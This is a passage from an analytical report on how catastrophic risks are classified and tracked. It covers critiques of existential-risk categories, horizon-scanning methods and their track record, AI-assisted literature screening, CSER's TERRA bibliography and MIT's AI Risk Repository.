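Alternatives to hazard lists have been available since 2018, but they have had little influence. In May 2021, two papers by Nick Bostrom that define existential risk had a combined 1,046 citations, while the paper by Liu and colleagues had 24. The comparison is unfair because the latter paper is newer, but Cremer and Kemp argue in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that the imbalance is part of a wider problem.

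Cremer and Kemp say that a "techno-utopian approach" has dominated the study of existential risk. It combines transhumanism, which values developing people into something beyond human; total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest total well-being; and strong longtermism, which holds that the best choice is often the one with the best effects on the far future. Under Bostrom's definition, a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress counts as an existential catastrophe, just as extinction does. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree.

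Cremer and Kemp also object to the resulting categories. Toby Ord, for example, separates direct risks, such as hostile AI, from "risk factors" that make other catastrophes more likely. They argue that nobody understands society well enough to separate the two. In their view, researchers call a risk direct when they can explain fully how it would kill everyone, which favours speculative dangers over those with better data, such as climate change.

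Another objection is that the field treats risk as hazard alone. Cremer and Kemp want assessors to include vulnerability, exposure and the dangers of the response itself, such as the abuse of emergency powers. They also think it is wrong to assume that dangerous technologies are bound to arrive, which makes it seem pointless to ask who builds them or whether to stop. They point to the 1976 treaty against the hostile use of environmental modification, which seems to have curtailed research on weather weapons.

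Their evidence that the values are uncommon is reasonable. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and 90% of the 760 respondents to a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association were men. But this does not show that these values produced the simple models. The British register is also largely a list of hazards, and it exists to help departments plan for emergencies, which has nothing to do with transhumanism. Administrative convenience better explains its format. The case for richer models is therefore stronger than the claim about where the simple ones came from.

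In the online discussion of *Democratising Risk*, one critic complained that the paper covered too much and often asserted its case without arguing for it. The critic also thought it ignored the defenders' answers, including the reasons for slowing some technologies while speeding up others, and did not explain how future generations could take part in democratic decisions. Another possible reply is that the main priorities do not depend on the disputed philosophy, since someone who cares only about people alive today still has good reason to prevent a pandemic that could kill a billion of them. This is a good defence of work on pandemics, but it does not settle whether a world without technological progress belongs in the same category as extinction.

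Part of the criticism is now out of date. In 2021, Cremer and Kemp could say that fears about AI depended on assumptions about a system nobody had built. AI models can now do many hours of skilled software work, so their capabilities can be measured. How those capabilities could lead to extinction is still speculative. Chin noted in 2025 that arguments for a sudden AI takeover typically do not spell out the physical steps.

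### Who should set the categories?

AI companies already set some categories when they decide which dangers to test for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one developer 10% for justifying the risks it left out. The developer omits nuclear risks, persuasion, loss of control and AI that automates AI research from its framework without giving reasons. It considers only outcomes that existing tools could not already produce in the same way, for example at the same scale or cost. Companies also have a reason to keep the list short, since each new category may bring more tests and delays.

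Cremer and Kemp would give the public more of the decision. They propose a more diverse field of researchers and assemblies in which citizens deliberate about policies before they are adopted. Kemp, Xu and colleagues, in *Reply to Bhowmik et al*, similarly want assessments of catastrophic climate risk to feed into open democratic deliberation. Cremer and Kemp rely partly on theoretical work showing that a diverse group can outperform a less diverse one whose members are individually more accurate. That work is encouraging, but designing a classification scheme is quite different from solving a problem with a known answer.

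Cremer and Kemp also suggest separating the study of catastrophes from the ethics of which futures are desirable, and the work of classification could be divided in a similar way. Citizens are well placed to decide which losses count as catastrophic, because the answer depends on values. Specialists are better placed to decide whether a virus and a computer worm spread in similar enough ways to share a category. Because any set of categories will be partly arbitrary, as Cremer and Kemp accept, specialists should make their choices public, including their reasons for leaving a risk out, so that outsiders can challenge them.

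### The cost of changing a category

Improving a classification scheme can make old figures impossible to compare with new ones. Chin writes that an earlier version of China's AI safety framework divided risks into those inherent in the technology and those arising from its application. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, version 3.0 has endogenous, application and derivative risks, along with a separate framework for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

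When a classification scheme changes, assessors have to recode the old entries, which means rereading them and assigning them to the new categories, before they can compare counts from before and after the change. Suppose an assessor recorded 60 application incidents under the old scheme and 50 a year later under the new one. If 20 of the original 60 would now count as derivative, application incidents rose by a quarter, from 40 to 50, even though the recorded counts fell by a sixth.

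Recoding 1,000 entries would take about 330 hours if two readers each spent ten minutes on every entry. Recoding a random sample of 100 would take about 33 hours and give a rough estimate of how many entries had moved to a different category. Neither method works if the old entries lack detail. For example, readers can't tell from an entry labelled only "pandemic" whether AI helped to design the pathogen.

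Some classification schemes make it easier to add categories. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) gives numbered codes to seven categories and 20 subcategories of AI behaviour, so researchers can add a category without altering the rest of their testing system. The old codes keep their meaning if the new category covers something that was previously missing, but old results need recoding if it replaces part of an existing category.

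The AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) classifies each risk separately by cause and by domain, as *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (2026) explains. The causal classification covers details including whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether the harm was intentional and when it arose. The domain is the type of risk, such as misinformation or privacy. The repository's editors can therefore add a subdomain, as they did for risks from several AI agents interacting, without changing the causal codes.

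Probability estimates are harder to convert than counts. If experts gave a single figure for engineered pandemics in 2020, nobody can now work out how much of that risk they attributed to AI. Asking them again would not recover the old judgement, because they know what has happened since. Assessors who change a category should therefore collect estimates under both the old and the new definitions for at least one edition.

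## How does horizon scanning find new risks, and how often is it right?

Assessors can't classify a new risk until someone notices it. Horizon scanning is a structured search for early signs of little-known developments that could matter greatly. It looks for opportunities as well as threats, and most scans don't concern global catastrophe. The best evidence on how well it works comes from two series of scans, one on nature conservation and one on bioengineering.

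The conservation series began because conservationists failed to foresee the environmental harm from biofuels. In 2006 President George W. Bush announced a programme to introduce biofuels, and the European Union followed with similar policies. Conservationists had not discussed the harm, which became apparent only much later. Sutherland and Ockendon's *Conservation issues on the horizon* describes how this persuaded Bill Sutherland, a conservation scientist, that his colleagues might have seen the issue coming if they had been looking. He organised the first scan in 2009, and there has been one every year since. After ten years the annual budget was £9,000, which presumably does not pay for the experts' time.

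### From 96 suggestions to 15 issues

*A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* (Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, 2026) describes the current procedure. The 26 participants, who were scientists, practitioners and policymakers, canvassed an estimated 700 people between them. Each participant then submitted two to five issues that could affect wildlife in the next five to ten years, for a total of 96. The organisers excluded six about current changes in funding and merged some duplicates, which left 88.

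Each participant then privately scored all 88 issues from 1 to 1,000 for novelty and potential impact. People tire when they score a long list, so the organisers sent out the list in three different orders. They converted the scores to ranks and kept roughly the top 40%, excluding any issue that more than 55% of participants had already heard of. Participants could argue for keeping an issue that was about to be dropped, and they saved one.

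That left 35 issues for a workshop in September 2025. Beforehand, each participant researched four or five issues that others had submitted. The group discussed the issues one at a time, and everyone rescored each one after its discussion. The 15 with the best median ranks became the published list. They include the plastic cable that military drones leave behind in Ukraine, weight-loss drugs that could change how much farmland the world needs, and mirror biomolecules, which are mirror-image versions of the molecules of life.

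Broadly worded issues tend to score well because everybody recognises their importance, but they are usually well known and too vague to act on. For the 2017 bioengineering scan reported in *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, Wintle, Boehm and colleagues gave participants an example written at five levels of detail. "Dual-use research", meaning research that could help or harm people, was too broad, a single symposium about it was too narrow, and a change in the rules for one kind of dual-use experiment was about right.

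### Why participants score in private

The bioengineering scan of 2020 used the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), a recent version of the Delphi technique, in which experts make anonymous judgements, learn what the others think and then revise their own. Kemp, Adam and colleagues explain in *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* that the scores stay anonymous in both rounds so that peer pressure does not distort them.

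Participants score privately before the discussion to record what each person thinks independently. If a famous professor announced a score first, others might drift towards it, and the average of 25 scores would then contain little more information than the professor's. Participants score privately again afterwards so that they can change their minds, or refuse to, without embarrassment. The organisers do not ask the group to agree.

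Participants also use the scale differently. One may give most issues between 600 and 800, while another uses the whole range. The bioengineering scans therefore converted each score to a standard score:

*z* = (score − that participant's average score) ÷ the standard deviation of that participant's scores.

If one person's scores average 700 with a standard deviation of 100, a score of 800 gives *z* = 1. A score of 600 from someone whose scores average 400 with a standard deviation of 200 also gives *z* = 1, so the two scores count equally. The organisers then averaged the *z*-scores for each issue.

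The conservation scans use the median rank instead, so that a few extreme scores can't decide the result. But the median can also hide a catastrophic risk that only a minority of participants recognise. Suppose 10 of 26 participants understand a danger well and rank it first, while the other 16 rank it sixtieth. Its median rank is 60, and it drops off the list unless someone argues for keeping it.

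Kemp and colleagues added safeguards against groupthink. At least two "cynics" researched each shortlisted issue, and the person who had proposed it had to stay silent until three others had spoken. The organisers also secretly appointed devil's advocates. Two proposed more speculative issues at the start, and another two argued against the prevailing view at the workshop. Four of the nine speculative proposals reached the final list, compared with 16 of the other 74 issues. The higher rate is encouraging, but with only two people and nine proposals it could easily be luck.

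The discussion seems to have changed the ranking considerably. Eleven of the final 20 issues, including four of the top five, had ranked outside the top 20 in the first round. However, only 25 of the 38 participants could attend the workshop, so some of the change may have come from having fewer scorers. A large change also doesn't prove that the second ranking was better.

There is some evidence that structured methods of this kind improve judgement. Kemp and colleagues cite early studies in which IDEA did well against prediction markets, and a review which found that a long-running Delphi exercise on health care was right about 14 of 18 developments. The questions in those exercises had checkable answers, but a horizon scan score combines plausibility, novelty and impact, and no later event can show that an issue deserved a score of 700 rather than 500.

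### The bioengineering scans of 2017 and 2020

The 2017 scan had 27 participants, all from the UK and the US, who cut 70 issues to 34 and then to 20. The 2020 scan had 38 participants from 13 countries, who cut 83 issues to 41 and then to 20. Both groups sorted their final issues by when they expected them to become relevant. The 2017 group expected five issues to become relevant within five years, ten in five to ten years, and five after more than ten years. The 2020 group placed five, nine and six issues in the same periods.

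Kemp and colleagues describe what had happened to four of the 2017 issues by the time of the second scan:

| Issue in 2017 | Expected to be relevant | Developments by 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Human genome editing | Within 5 years | He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls with edited genomes |
| Enhanced photosynthesis in crops | Within 5 years | A study reported about 20% more plant growth in the field |
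| Defence agencies' research in bioengineering | Within 5 years | Military funding remained substantial, for example for mosquito-repellent skin |
| Platform technologies against pandemics | After more than 10 years | Developers based many COVID-19 vaccine candidates on existing platforms |

The near-term entries did well, although the one on defence research mostly described something already under way. The US defence research agency DARPA had spent $110 million on synthetic biology in 2014.

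The last entry is platform technologies, which are reusable systems that can quickly produce tests, vaccines or treatments for different diseases. The 2017 group recognised their importance but did not expect them to become relevant until after 2027. They became relevant in 2020, at least seven years earlier. Some platforms already existed, such as standard components for influenza vaccines. The sudden need for platform technologies probably mattered more in 2020 than any change in the technology, and a panel of bioengineers was poorly placed to predict when that need would arise.

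Wintle and colleagues had warned that relevance, meaning how soon an issue could measurably interact with risks to society, was a "subjective and fuzzy measure". This interaction may happen well before a technology is mature. An assessor who had used the 2017 date to schedule the next review of vaccine platforms would have missed the pandemic. The lists are therefore more useful for choosing which issues to monitor than for scheduling reviews.

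These four cases do not give a success rate, because Kemp and colleagues picked issues that seemed to have become more prominent. They told the journal's reviewers that a full check of the 2017 list would need a separate study.

The two lists also differ substantially, despite nearly identical methods. Half of the 2020 participants were new, research had advanced, and the organisers had broadened their definition of bioengineering. In 2017, participants voted to remove brain–machine interfaces as out of scope, but under the broader definition, electronic probes that mimic neurons made the 2020 list. A scan can therefore miss an issue because of how its scope is defined, just as a risk register can miss one because of its categories.

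Some turnover in the list is deliberate, because scans exclude issues that have become well known. An issue can therefore disappear from the list while the risk grows. An institution that replaced its old list with each new one would stop monitoring such issues as the evidence for them became stronger.

### Ten years after the first conservation scan

The most thorough check is *Ten Years On*, which reviewed how the 15 issues from the 2009 conservation scan had developed in the scientific literature and the news media. Five issues, including microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and environmental sensing with mobile devices, had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had a low effect, and three had not emerged.

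The success rate is therefore 33% if only widespread effects count and 73% if moderate ones do too. With just 15 issues, neither figure is precise. A result of 11 out of 15 would not be surprising even if the scan's long-run rate were as low as 45% or as high as 92%. The organisers of the scans were also judging their own work. Sutherland and Ockendon say that almost all the issues had increased in importance, which is a rather generous reading of the result.

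Both percentages measure precision, the share of the issues on the list that turned out to matter. They don't measure recall, the share of all the important developments that the scan found. If the scan caught 11 of 15 similarly important developments that affected conservation during the decade, its recall was 73%, but if there were 50 such developments, its recall was 22%. The review started from the scan's own list, so it could not have detected another case like biofuels. Recall matters more than precision for catastrophic risks, because a false alarm wastes some experts' time but a missed danger may leave a country unprepared.

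There is also no baseline for comparison. Perhaps most issues that a well-informed biologist would have suggested in 2009 became more important over the next ten years. One way to find out is to track the issues that the panel rejected. Kemp and colleagues published the scores for all 83 candidates, so somebody could check around 2030 whether the 20 selected issues had grown more in importance than the 63 rejected ones.

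*Scanning the horizon for emerging environmental threats and opportunities* points out that an issue may never materialise because the scan prompted people to deal with it early, so a low success rate may even mean that the scan worked. This explanation is doubtful for the 2009 list. One of the issues that failed to emerge was a change in the bacteria that remove nitrogen from sediments, and few organisations had planned to act on it.

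The 2026 conservation scan includes a shorter look back at the 2016 edition. Sutherland and colleagues single out one issue from that year, the rise of artificial superintelligence, as having developed rapidly. The 2016 panel had thus listed a technology whose main effects lie far outside conservation. But this single example does not establish how often the panel was right or which issues it missed.

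### Scanning with AI

A panel can only consider what its members and their contacts come across, while AI can read far more. In 2018 a team at Britain's public health agency spent half of each day combing nearly a hundred online sources for rumours of disease. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agency's successor, the UK Health Security Agency, has been using language models to do part of this work. The models go through news from around the world in more than 100 languages, remove duplicates and identify which disease or symptom appeared, where and when. The World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025) reports that most of the foresight practitioners it surveyed now use AI, though many worry about the quality of the results.

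The simplest use is to sort documents so that people read the most promising ones first, as reviewers of scientific publications also do. *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence* (Schmidt, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested such a tool on 12 collections of documents from real health scans. It estimated that the tool could save around 65% of the reading, compared with reading in random order, while still finding 95% of the items that an analyst had marked as relevant. But in a live scan nobody knows when 95% have been found, and with a cautious stopping rule the saving fell to about 20%.

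The results also depended heavily on the material. The basic version of the tool cut the reading by 56% for a scan of AI in clinical trials, but by almost nothing for 1,262 news articles about quantum technologies. After reading half of those articles, an analyst using the tool would have found 53% of the relevant ones, barely better than chance. This matters because the earliest signs of a new development often appear in the news.

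False alarms are hard to avoid when relevant items are rare. In one of the 12 collections, on women's health, only 5 of 677 items were relevant. A filter that caught all five and wrongly flagged one in ten of the others would produce 67 false alarms, or about 13 for every relevant item.

Finding documents is easier than recognising which ideas in them will matter. In *BackTrend*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI systems could recognise such ideas. Starting from 25 established topics in AI research, they identified 66 early lines of work, on 18 of the topics, that had been obscure at first and later grew. They then asked seven AI systems for at least ten such early signals on each topic, using only evidence from before 2024. The best system's top ten suggestions covered 18.5% of the known signals, and its F1, which combines precision and recall, was 10.1%.

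The F1 score understates how well the system performed. Each list of ten or more suggestions was checked against only about two known signals, so even a system that found them all would typically have scored little more than a third. Zhou and colleagues also asked two people to judge a sample of 100 apparent false alarms. One considered 57% of them plausible and the other 49%, so roughly half of the apparent errors may have been reasonable suggestions missing from the answer list.

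In other ways the test was easier than real scanning. The systems were given the topics that had become important, whereas a real scanner has to guess. Some models were also trained on texts written after 2023, which may have included the answers. More searching helped only up to a point. One research agent covered 6.6% of the signals without searching the literature, 18.2% with up to eight rounds of searches and 10.4% with unlimited searches. No human panel took the test, so the results don't show whether people would have done better. The models tested, such as GPT-5.4, are no longer the strongest.

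*Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) compared the risks identified by AI agents with those identified by people. It covered four uses of AI, ranging from chatbot companions, which are already common, to an app for arranging one's own death, which is only a concept. The agents worked through a Futures Wheel, an exercise that starts with a development and repeatedly asks what would happen next. Their output yielded 103 systemic risks, meaning ones with wide and possibly cascading effects on society. In the same exercise, 42 experts and 42 laypeople named narrower sets of risks. For one of the uses, only 24% of the risks that people named were systemic.

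The experts named fewer risks than the agents, but other specialists judged the experts' risks more likely to happen. Seven leaders in the relevant fields reviewed 85 of the agents' risks and added 19 that the agents had missed. The researchers filtered the agents' output for systemic risks, which may explain part of the agents' lead. Nobody yet knows which list was right, because the specialists were rating opinions about the future.

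Asking a chatbot to imitate a panel is less promising. In 2023 Miles and colleagues asked a chatbot to guess how experts would vote on the likely cause of future pandemics, and compared its guess with the votes of real experts in Brazil. The experts overwhelmingly chose viruses, while the chatbot gave bacteria a substantial share of the votes. Miles and colleagues suggest using such differences to provoke discussion, but warn that people have to check the output because chatbots invent things.

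Fröhling and colleagues recommend using AI to widen the search and people to judge the results. This suits horizon scanning because participants can reconsider an undervalued issue during discussion, but not one that nobody submitted. However, participants already tire when they score 88 issues, and an AI system could easily add hundreds more.

### Do the findings reach decisions?

A scan may be right and still make no difference. After the 2009 conservation scan, twelve organisations, including government agencies, charities and a United Nations centre, tested a way of using its results. In *Enhancing the value of horizon scanning through collaborative review*, Sutherland, Allison and colleagues asked each organisation to rate the 15 issues for impact on its own work and for urgency, on a scale from "not planning to track" to "committed to responding now". The organisations then saw one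 another's ratings and could change their own.

Seeing the other ratings raised the share of organisations expecting to act by 25–50% for eight of the 15 issues. Even so, the organisations were committed to responding immediately in only 7% of the final ratings. In another 34% they recognised a need for research or new policy, and in the rest they planned at most to watch for developments.

The scan gave early warning of microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, two of the five issues that had widespread effects within ten years, but most of the organisations chose to wait. Only 23% of their representatives had heard of microplastic pollution before the scan, and the typical organisation decided to track it without acting. For synthetic meat, the typical choice was to respond only after major developments, and none of the twelve organisations planned to work on it.

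By the ten-year review, awareness of the issues had grown. *Ten Years On* reports that the share of conservation organisations working on an issue had risen for nine of the 15 and fallen for six. The scan's contribution to the increase is hard to judge, since newspapers were covering microplastics by then. A scan's effect is clearer when it leads to a plan. Kemp and colleagues report that scans of Antarctic science have directed funding and policy, and a follow-up project worked out what technology, transport and international cooperation the research would need.

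Waiting can be sensible if an organisation knows what it is waiting for. Sutherland and colleagues therefore asked the twelve organisations what would make them treat an issue as more urgent. Butterfly Conservation, for example, would reconsider synthetic meat if production costs fell substantially. Other triggers could be met only after harm had begun. Fauna & Flora International would reconsider microplastics if there were evidence that they were affecting whole populations. A trigger of this kind would come too late for a hazard that could kill millions of people.

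A trigger's wording determines how much warning it gives. One issue on the list was cooling the planet by putting particles into the upper atmosphere. Britain's Royal Society for the Protection of Birds would raise its rating once a government or company started doing this, while the United Nations centre would do so as soon as anyone seriously considered it.

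## How can the research record be kept current and open to checking?

An organisation that decides to wait for more evidence needs a way to notice when that evidence arrives. The traditional method is a systematic review, in which researchers search the literature, select publications by stated criteria and combine the findings. *Comparing supervised machine learning and large language models in title-abstract screening* (Aigner, Ganzinger and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that such a review takes more than 60 weeks on average. New studies change its conclusions after about 5.5 years, or 2.7 years in a fast-moving field such as cardiology. A review of AI risks could easily be out of date before it is finished.

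A living database is a public collection of evidence that its editors revise continually or at short intervals, keeping a record of each version. Researchers can use it to avoid collecting the evidence again for each assessment. Examples include CSER's bibliography of research on global catastrophic risk as a whole and a catalogue at MIT of risks from AI.

### How TERRA works

CSER calls its bibliography The Existential Risk Research Assessment, or TERRA. *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning*, by Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues, describes how they built it. They searched Scopus with the keywords used for the older list that ended in 2013. When the search missed a publication that was on the old list and in Scopus, they added a keyword that would find it, unless every such keyword was too general. The final terms include "human extinction" and "doomsday" but not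 the names of particular hazards. The search also covers reference lists, so it can find a paper that never mentions existential risk but cites work that does.

A publication counts as relevant only if it explicitly addresses the possibility, probability, impact or management of a global catastrophe. A paper on the chance of an asteroid killing everyone qualifies, but one on the geological traces of a past asteroid strike does not.

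Volunteers applied these criteria to titles and abstracts, which a website showed them in random order. Anyone could take part, and people who judged at least 500 publications could become co-authors. By 31 August 2018, 51 people had judged 10,001 of the 12,635 publications in the database, and 2,313 of those had been marked as relevant by at least one person.

The volunteers often disagreed about which publications were relevant. Of the 5,961 publications judged by at least two people, 1,722 had at least one vote for relevance, but only 628 of those, just over a third, had a second. CSER has since found that volunteers tend to be too permissive, especially at first, and its staff have removed some of the wrongly included papers by hand.

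Shackelford and colleagues then trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to estimate the probability that a new abstract is relevant. They trained it on 80% of the abstracts that volunteers had judged and tested it on the other 20%. Each month the system repeats the search, scores the new publications and emails those likely to be relevant to the volunteers. No publication enters the bibliography until at least one person has judged it.

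That last step catches papers that the network wrongly recommends, but it is much less effective at catching those the network wrongly rejects, because nobody may ever open them.

### The price of missing fewer papers

The people who run TERRA can choose how high a probability an abstract needs before the network recommends it. A low threshold finds more of the relevant papers (higher recall) but also lets in more irrelevant ones (lower precision). CSER's *Machine Learning* gives figures for three thresholds:

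| Setting | Recall | Precision | Papers flagged | Expected to be relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High recall | 95% | 21% | 1,133 | 238 |
| Medium recall | 76% | 34% | 437 | 148 |
| Low recall | 50% | 42% | 162 | 68 |

At the high-recall setting, a reader would go through 895 irrelevant abstracts to find 238 relevant ones. Moving from the low setting to the medium one means reading 275 more abstracts to find 80 more relevant papers, or 3.4 abstracts per paper. Moving from medium to high means reading another 696 abstracts to find 90 more papers, or 7.7 per paper. At a minute per abstract, the step from medium to high takes less than 12 hours, which is little time for a subject where one overlooked paper could matter a great deal.

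Dividing the expected number of relevant papers by the recall gives an estimate of the total number of relevant papers. This estimate is 250 for the high setting, 195 for the medium and 135 for the low. If all three settings were applied to the same unread papers, at most one of these totals can be right.

The likely reason is that CSER measured precision and recall on papers that volunteers had already judged, and the unread papers are different. CSER warns that the model will probably not perform the same on both. Shackelford and colleagues had also found that the share of relevant search results was falling over time, which would lower the precision on newer papers. The figure of 238 is therefore only a rough guide.

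A direct check would be to read a random sample of the papers the network rejected. If readers found no relevant papers in a sample of 300, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 of the rejected papers were relevant.

In August 2018, TERRA's high-recall network reduced the number of unjudged publications that people needed to read from 2,758 to 1,258, but missed an estimated 4% of the relevant ones. TERRA still appears to be running. CSER's *The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA)* offers monthly updates from June 2019 "to today", but that phrase does not confirm that the updates have continued. Other parts are visibly out of date, such as a map of the field's concepts that uses a snapshot from March 2020.

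### What language models now achieve

TERRA's network needed thousands of human judgements before it could sort anything. A language model can start from the written criteria, so its operators can change the definition of relevance without collecting new judgements. CSER accepts that language models may improve precision and recall at the same time, but thinks it may be too soon to adopt them.

AI systems have performed well at selecting studies for medical reviews. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* tested three models on five reviews and reported that two of the models found at least 90% of the relevant studies in every review and cut the reading by 62–97%. *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* reported that, in a two-year programme covering 20,594 abstracts, the systems achieved a "practical" recall of 89–98% and correctly rejected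 68–89% of the irrelevant abstracts.

These rates allow a rough comparison with TERRA. Shackelford and colleagues estimated that about 303 of the 2,758 unjudged publications in 2018 were relevant. If a language model screened those publications at the rates from the two-year programme, between 26% and 52% of the papers it flagged would be relevant, compared with 24% for TERRA's network at its high-recall setting. The model would produce between 0.9 and 2.9 false alarms for every relevant paper, compared with about 3.2 for TERRA's network, which is a reduction of roughly 10% to 70%.

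But relevance is easier to define in medicine, where a reviewer can ask whether a study tested a certain drug on a certain group of patients. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) is a closer match to TERRA. The review was about the social meaning of gaze, and many papers mention eye movements without discussing what those movements mean to other people. One lead researcher, a team of four assistants and several language models screened the same 1,131 records.

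In screening, both human methods and two runs of GPT-5.4 each found 82–83% of the 316 papers known to be eligible, while keeping 42–45% of all records for full reading. The true share of eligible papers found may be lower in each case, because nobody checked the full text of papers that had not been selected for retrieval.

The two runs of GPT-5.4 used the same instructions and the same records, yet they disagreed on 94 records. Of these, 29 were eligible papers that only one run had kept, or 9% of all eligible papers. An editor who looked only at the average scores would have missed this difference, because the two runs' averages were almost identical. Keeping any paper that either run selects would recover those 29, but it would require more reading.

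In other tests, results depended heavily on the question and the setup. *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025) found poor recall in one of its two reviews. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* tried 515 versions of the instructions on open models and found an average recall of 84%, with precision of only 19%. Stronger models have appeared since, but a good result on one review is still weak evidence that a model will do well on another.

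Aigner and colleagues compared a small language model with four trained classifiers, the same general kind of program as TERRA's network. The language model matched the 86% recall reported for a single human reader but kept more irrelevant papers. Three of the four classifiers missed more relevant papers than a human reader and kept fewer irrelevant ones. Aigner and colleagues recommend trained classifiers for extending existing reviews that are not critical. TERRA is an existing review, but it is hard to call non-critical because it covers ways civilisation might end.

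A language model is probably best used as an additional reader. If a paper goes forward whenever either the model or a person selects it, each can catch some papers the other misses. Cochrane, which sets the standard for medical reviews, is testing two AI tools with its own review teams and expected results in late 2026.

Even perfect screening would leave most of the work undone. If two people each read 1,133 abstracts at a minute per abstract, they would spend about 38 hours in total. One person would then need 238 hours to read the 238 relevant papers, at an hour each, before anyone could revise a risk estimate. Shackelford and colleagues imagine a "Doomsday Database" of probabilities and impacts extracted from the whole literature, but admit that it is difficult to see how to build it from a bibliography.

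### Whose research does the record contain?

Jehn and colleagues mapped the field differently. They searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of publications, for documents that mention "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", and found 3,437. They then grouped documents that cite the same sources and discarded groups on unrelated subjects, such as the existential risk that an illness poses to a patient. This left 1,105 documents in ten groups.

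The annual number of documents grew from about 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, doubling about every 3.3 years. Reading all of them would have meant reading less than one a month in 2010 and about three a week in 2023. TERRA's hand-checked papers show a similar trend.

The people who do this research are not very representative of the people at risk. Around 60% of the publications come from the United States and the United Kingdom, and few come from outside the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. About 75% of authors are men, including all ten of the most prolific. Software guessed each author's gender from the first name, so the percentage is approximate, but it is unlikely to be so far off that men are not the majority.

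The method probably exaggerates the dominance of English-speaking countries, because the search used English phrases. It also finds only researchers who use the field's own vocabulary. Nuclear war has no group of its own, even though people have studied it for about as long as climate change, perhaps because specialists on nuclear strategy don't call their subject a global catastrophic risk. Jehn and colleagues say that they tracked the literature that uses these terms, and that the relevant literature is much larger.

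TERRA has a similar weakness, which its neural network may reinforce. Volunteers agreed more often about papers on biotechnology, AI and climate change than about papers on the failure of ecosystems or social systems. A network trained on divided votes will probably be less confident about similar papers and recommend fewer of them. Shackelford and colleagues warn against marginalising the less distinctive risks, though they add that the distinctive ones may also be bigger.

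A database can be up to date with one community's work and still miss a danger that another community has been writing about for years. Specialists from neglected fields and regions can help prevent this by suggesting search terms and judging a sample of the results.

### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The entries in MIT's AI Risk Repository are risks, whereas TERRA's are publications. Each risk comes from a framework, meaning a published list or classification of AI risks. To find these frameworks, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024, *The AI Risk Repository*) searched Scopus and seven preprint servers in April 2024. With additions from reference lists and experts, they found 17,288 records. Software used the researchers' screening decisions to move records that were likely to be relevant up the queue. After the researchers had screened 7,945 records, their stopping rules suggested that further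 reading would find little, so they excluded the remaining 9,343 unread.

Of the 43 documents they kept, 21 came from the database search, 13 from following citations and 9 from experts. A database that relied on keywords alone would have missed about half of them.

The researchers then copied out the risks in each document, word for word where possible. Every entry includes its source, supporting quotations and page numbers, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* The editors then classify each risk by cause and by domain, so an entry about a model that leaks medical records goes under privacy and security whoever caused the leak.

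The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) lists four versions:

| Version | Frameworks added | Risk entries added |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | About 770 |
| December 2024 | 13 | About 300 |
| April 2025 | 9 | About 600 |
| December 2025 | 9 | About 200 |

After the first version, the MIT repository's editors relied on recommendations from experts and the public. By December 2025 they had received 122 and accepted 31. They accepted half of the recommendations in the first period but 9 of 78 in the second, perhaps because people had already suggested the best-known frameworks. A framework that nobody recommends may never enter the repository, whereas TERRA repeats its search every month.

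The updates have also slowed. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024) announced plans for quarterly updates in 2025, but only two followed that year. The initiative's August 2026 guide to the project's resources lists no version after December 2025. At the pace METR measured, the length of tasks AI models can handle has grown about tenfold since then.

The categories have changed less than the number of entries. Across the four versions, the editors added only one subdomain, in April 2025, for risks from interactions between AI agents. This suggests the original scheme was broad enough for most of what people were writing. Only 7% of the frameworks cover multi-agent risks.

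### Why the totals differ, and what they measure

The December 2025 announcement gives the total as over 1,700 risks in one passage and over 1,600, from 65 frameworks, further down. The smaller figure describes the previous version, which had 1,612 entries according to Burges Salmon's *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, a law firm's summary. Somebody probably updated the news and forgot to update the standard description below it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* page also still has the old figures, including "more than 1,600", which is true but out of date.

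Slattery and colleagues give the current total as 1,725 entries from 74 frameworks. That is 113 more than in April 2025, although the announcement reported about 200 new entries. The editors may have merged or deleted some older entries, or the published numbers may count different things. A list of every addition, merger and deletion would let readers quickly check which explanation is right.

These totals don't measure danger, because many frameworks describe the same risks and some divide them much more finely than others. One framework in the repository has more than 300 categories, while another has nine risks in three groups. Some documents added in December 2024 dated from as early as 2018, so the database grew partly because the editors were adding older work.

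Of the risks that the editors could classify by cause, 62% arise after an AI system is released and 13% before. These percentages have the same limitation, since they show only which risks existing frameworks cover, so they are not evidence that companies can worry less about what happens during development. Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe each risk is or how the risks interact. The initiative has since surveyed experts separately on which risks they expect to cause the most severe harm.

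The average framework covers only 8 of the repository's 24 subdomains, so an assessor can use the full list as a checklist and ask whether each omission was deliberate.

### Linking risks to incidents and countermeasures

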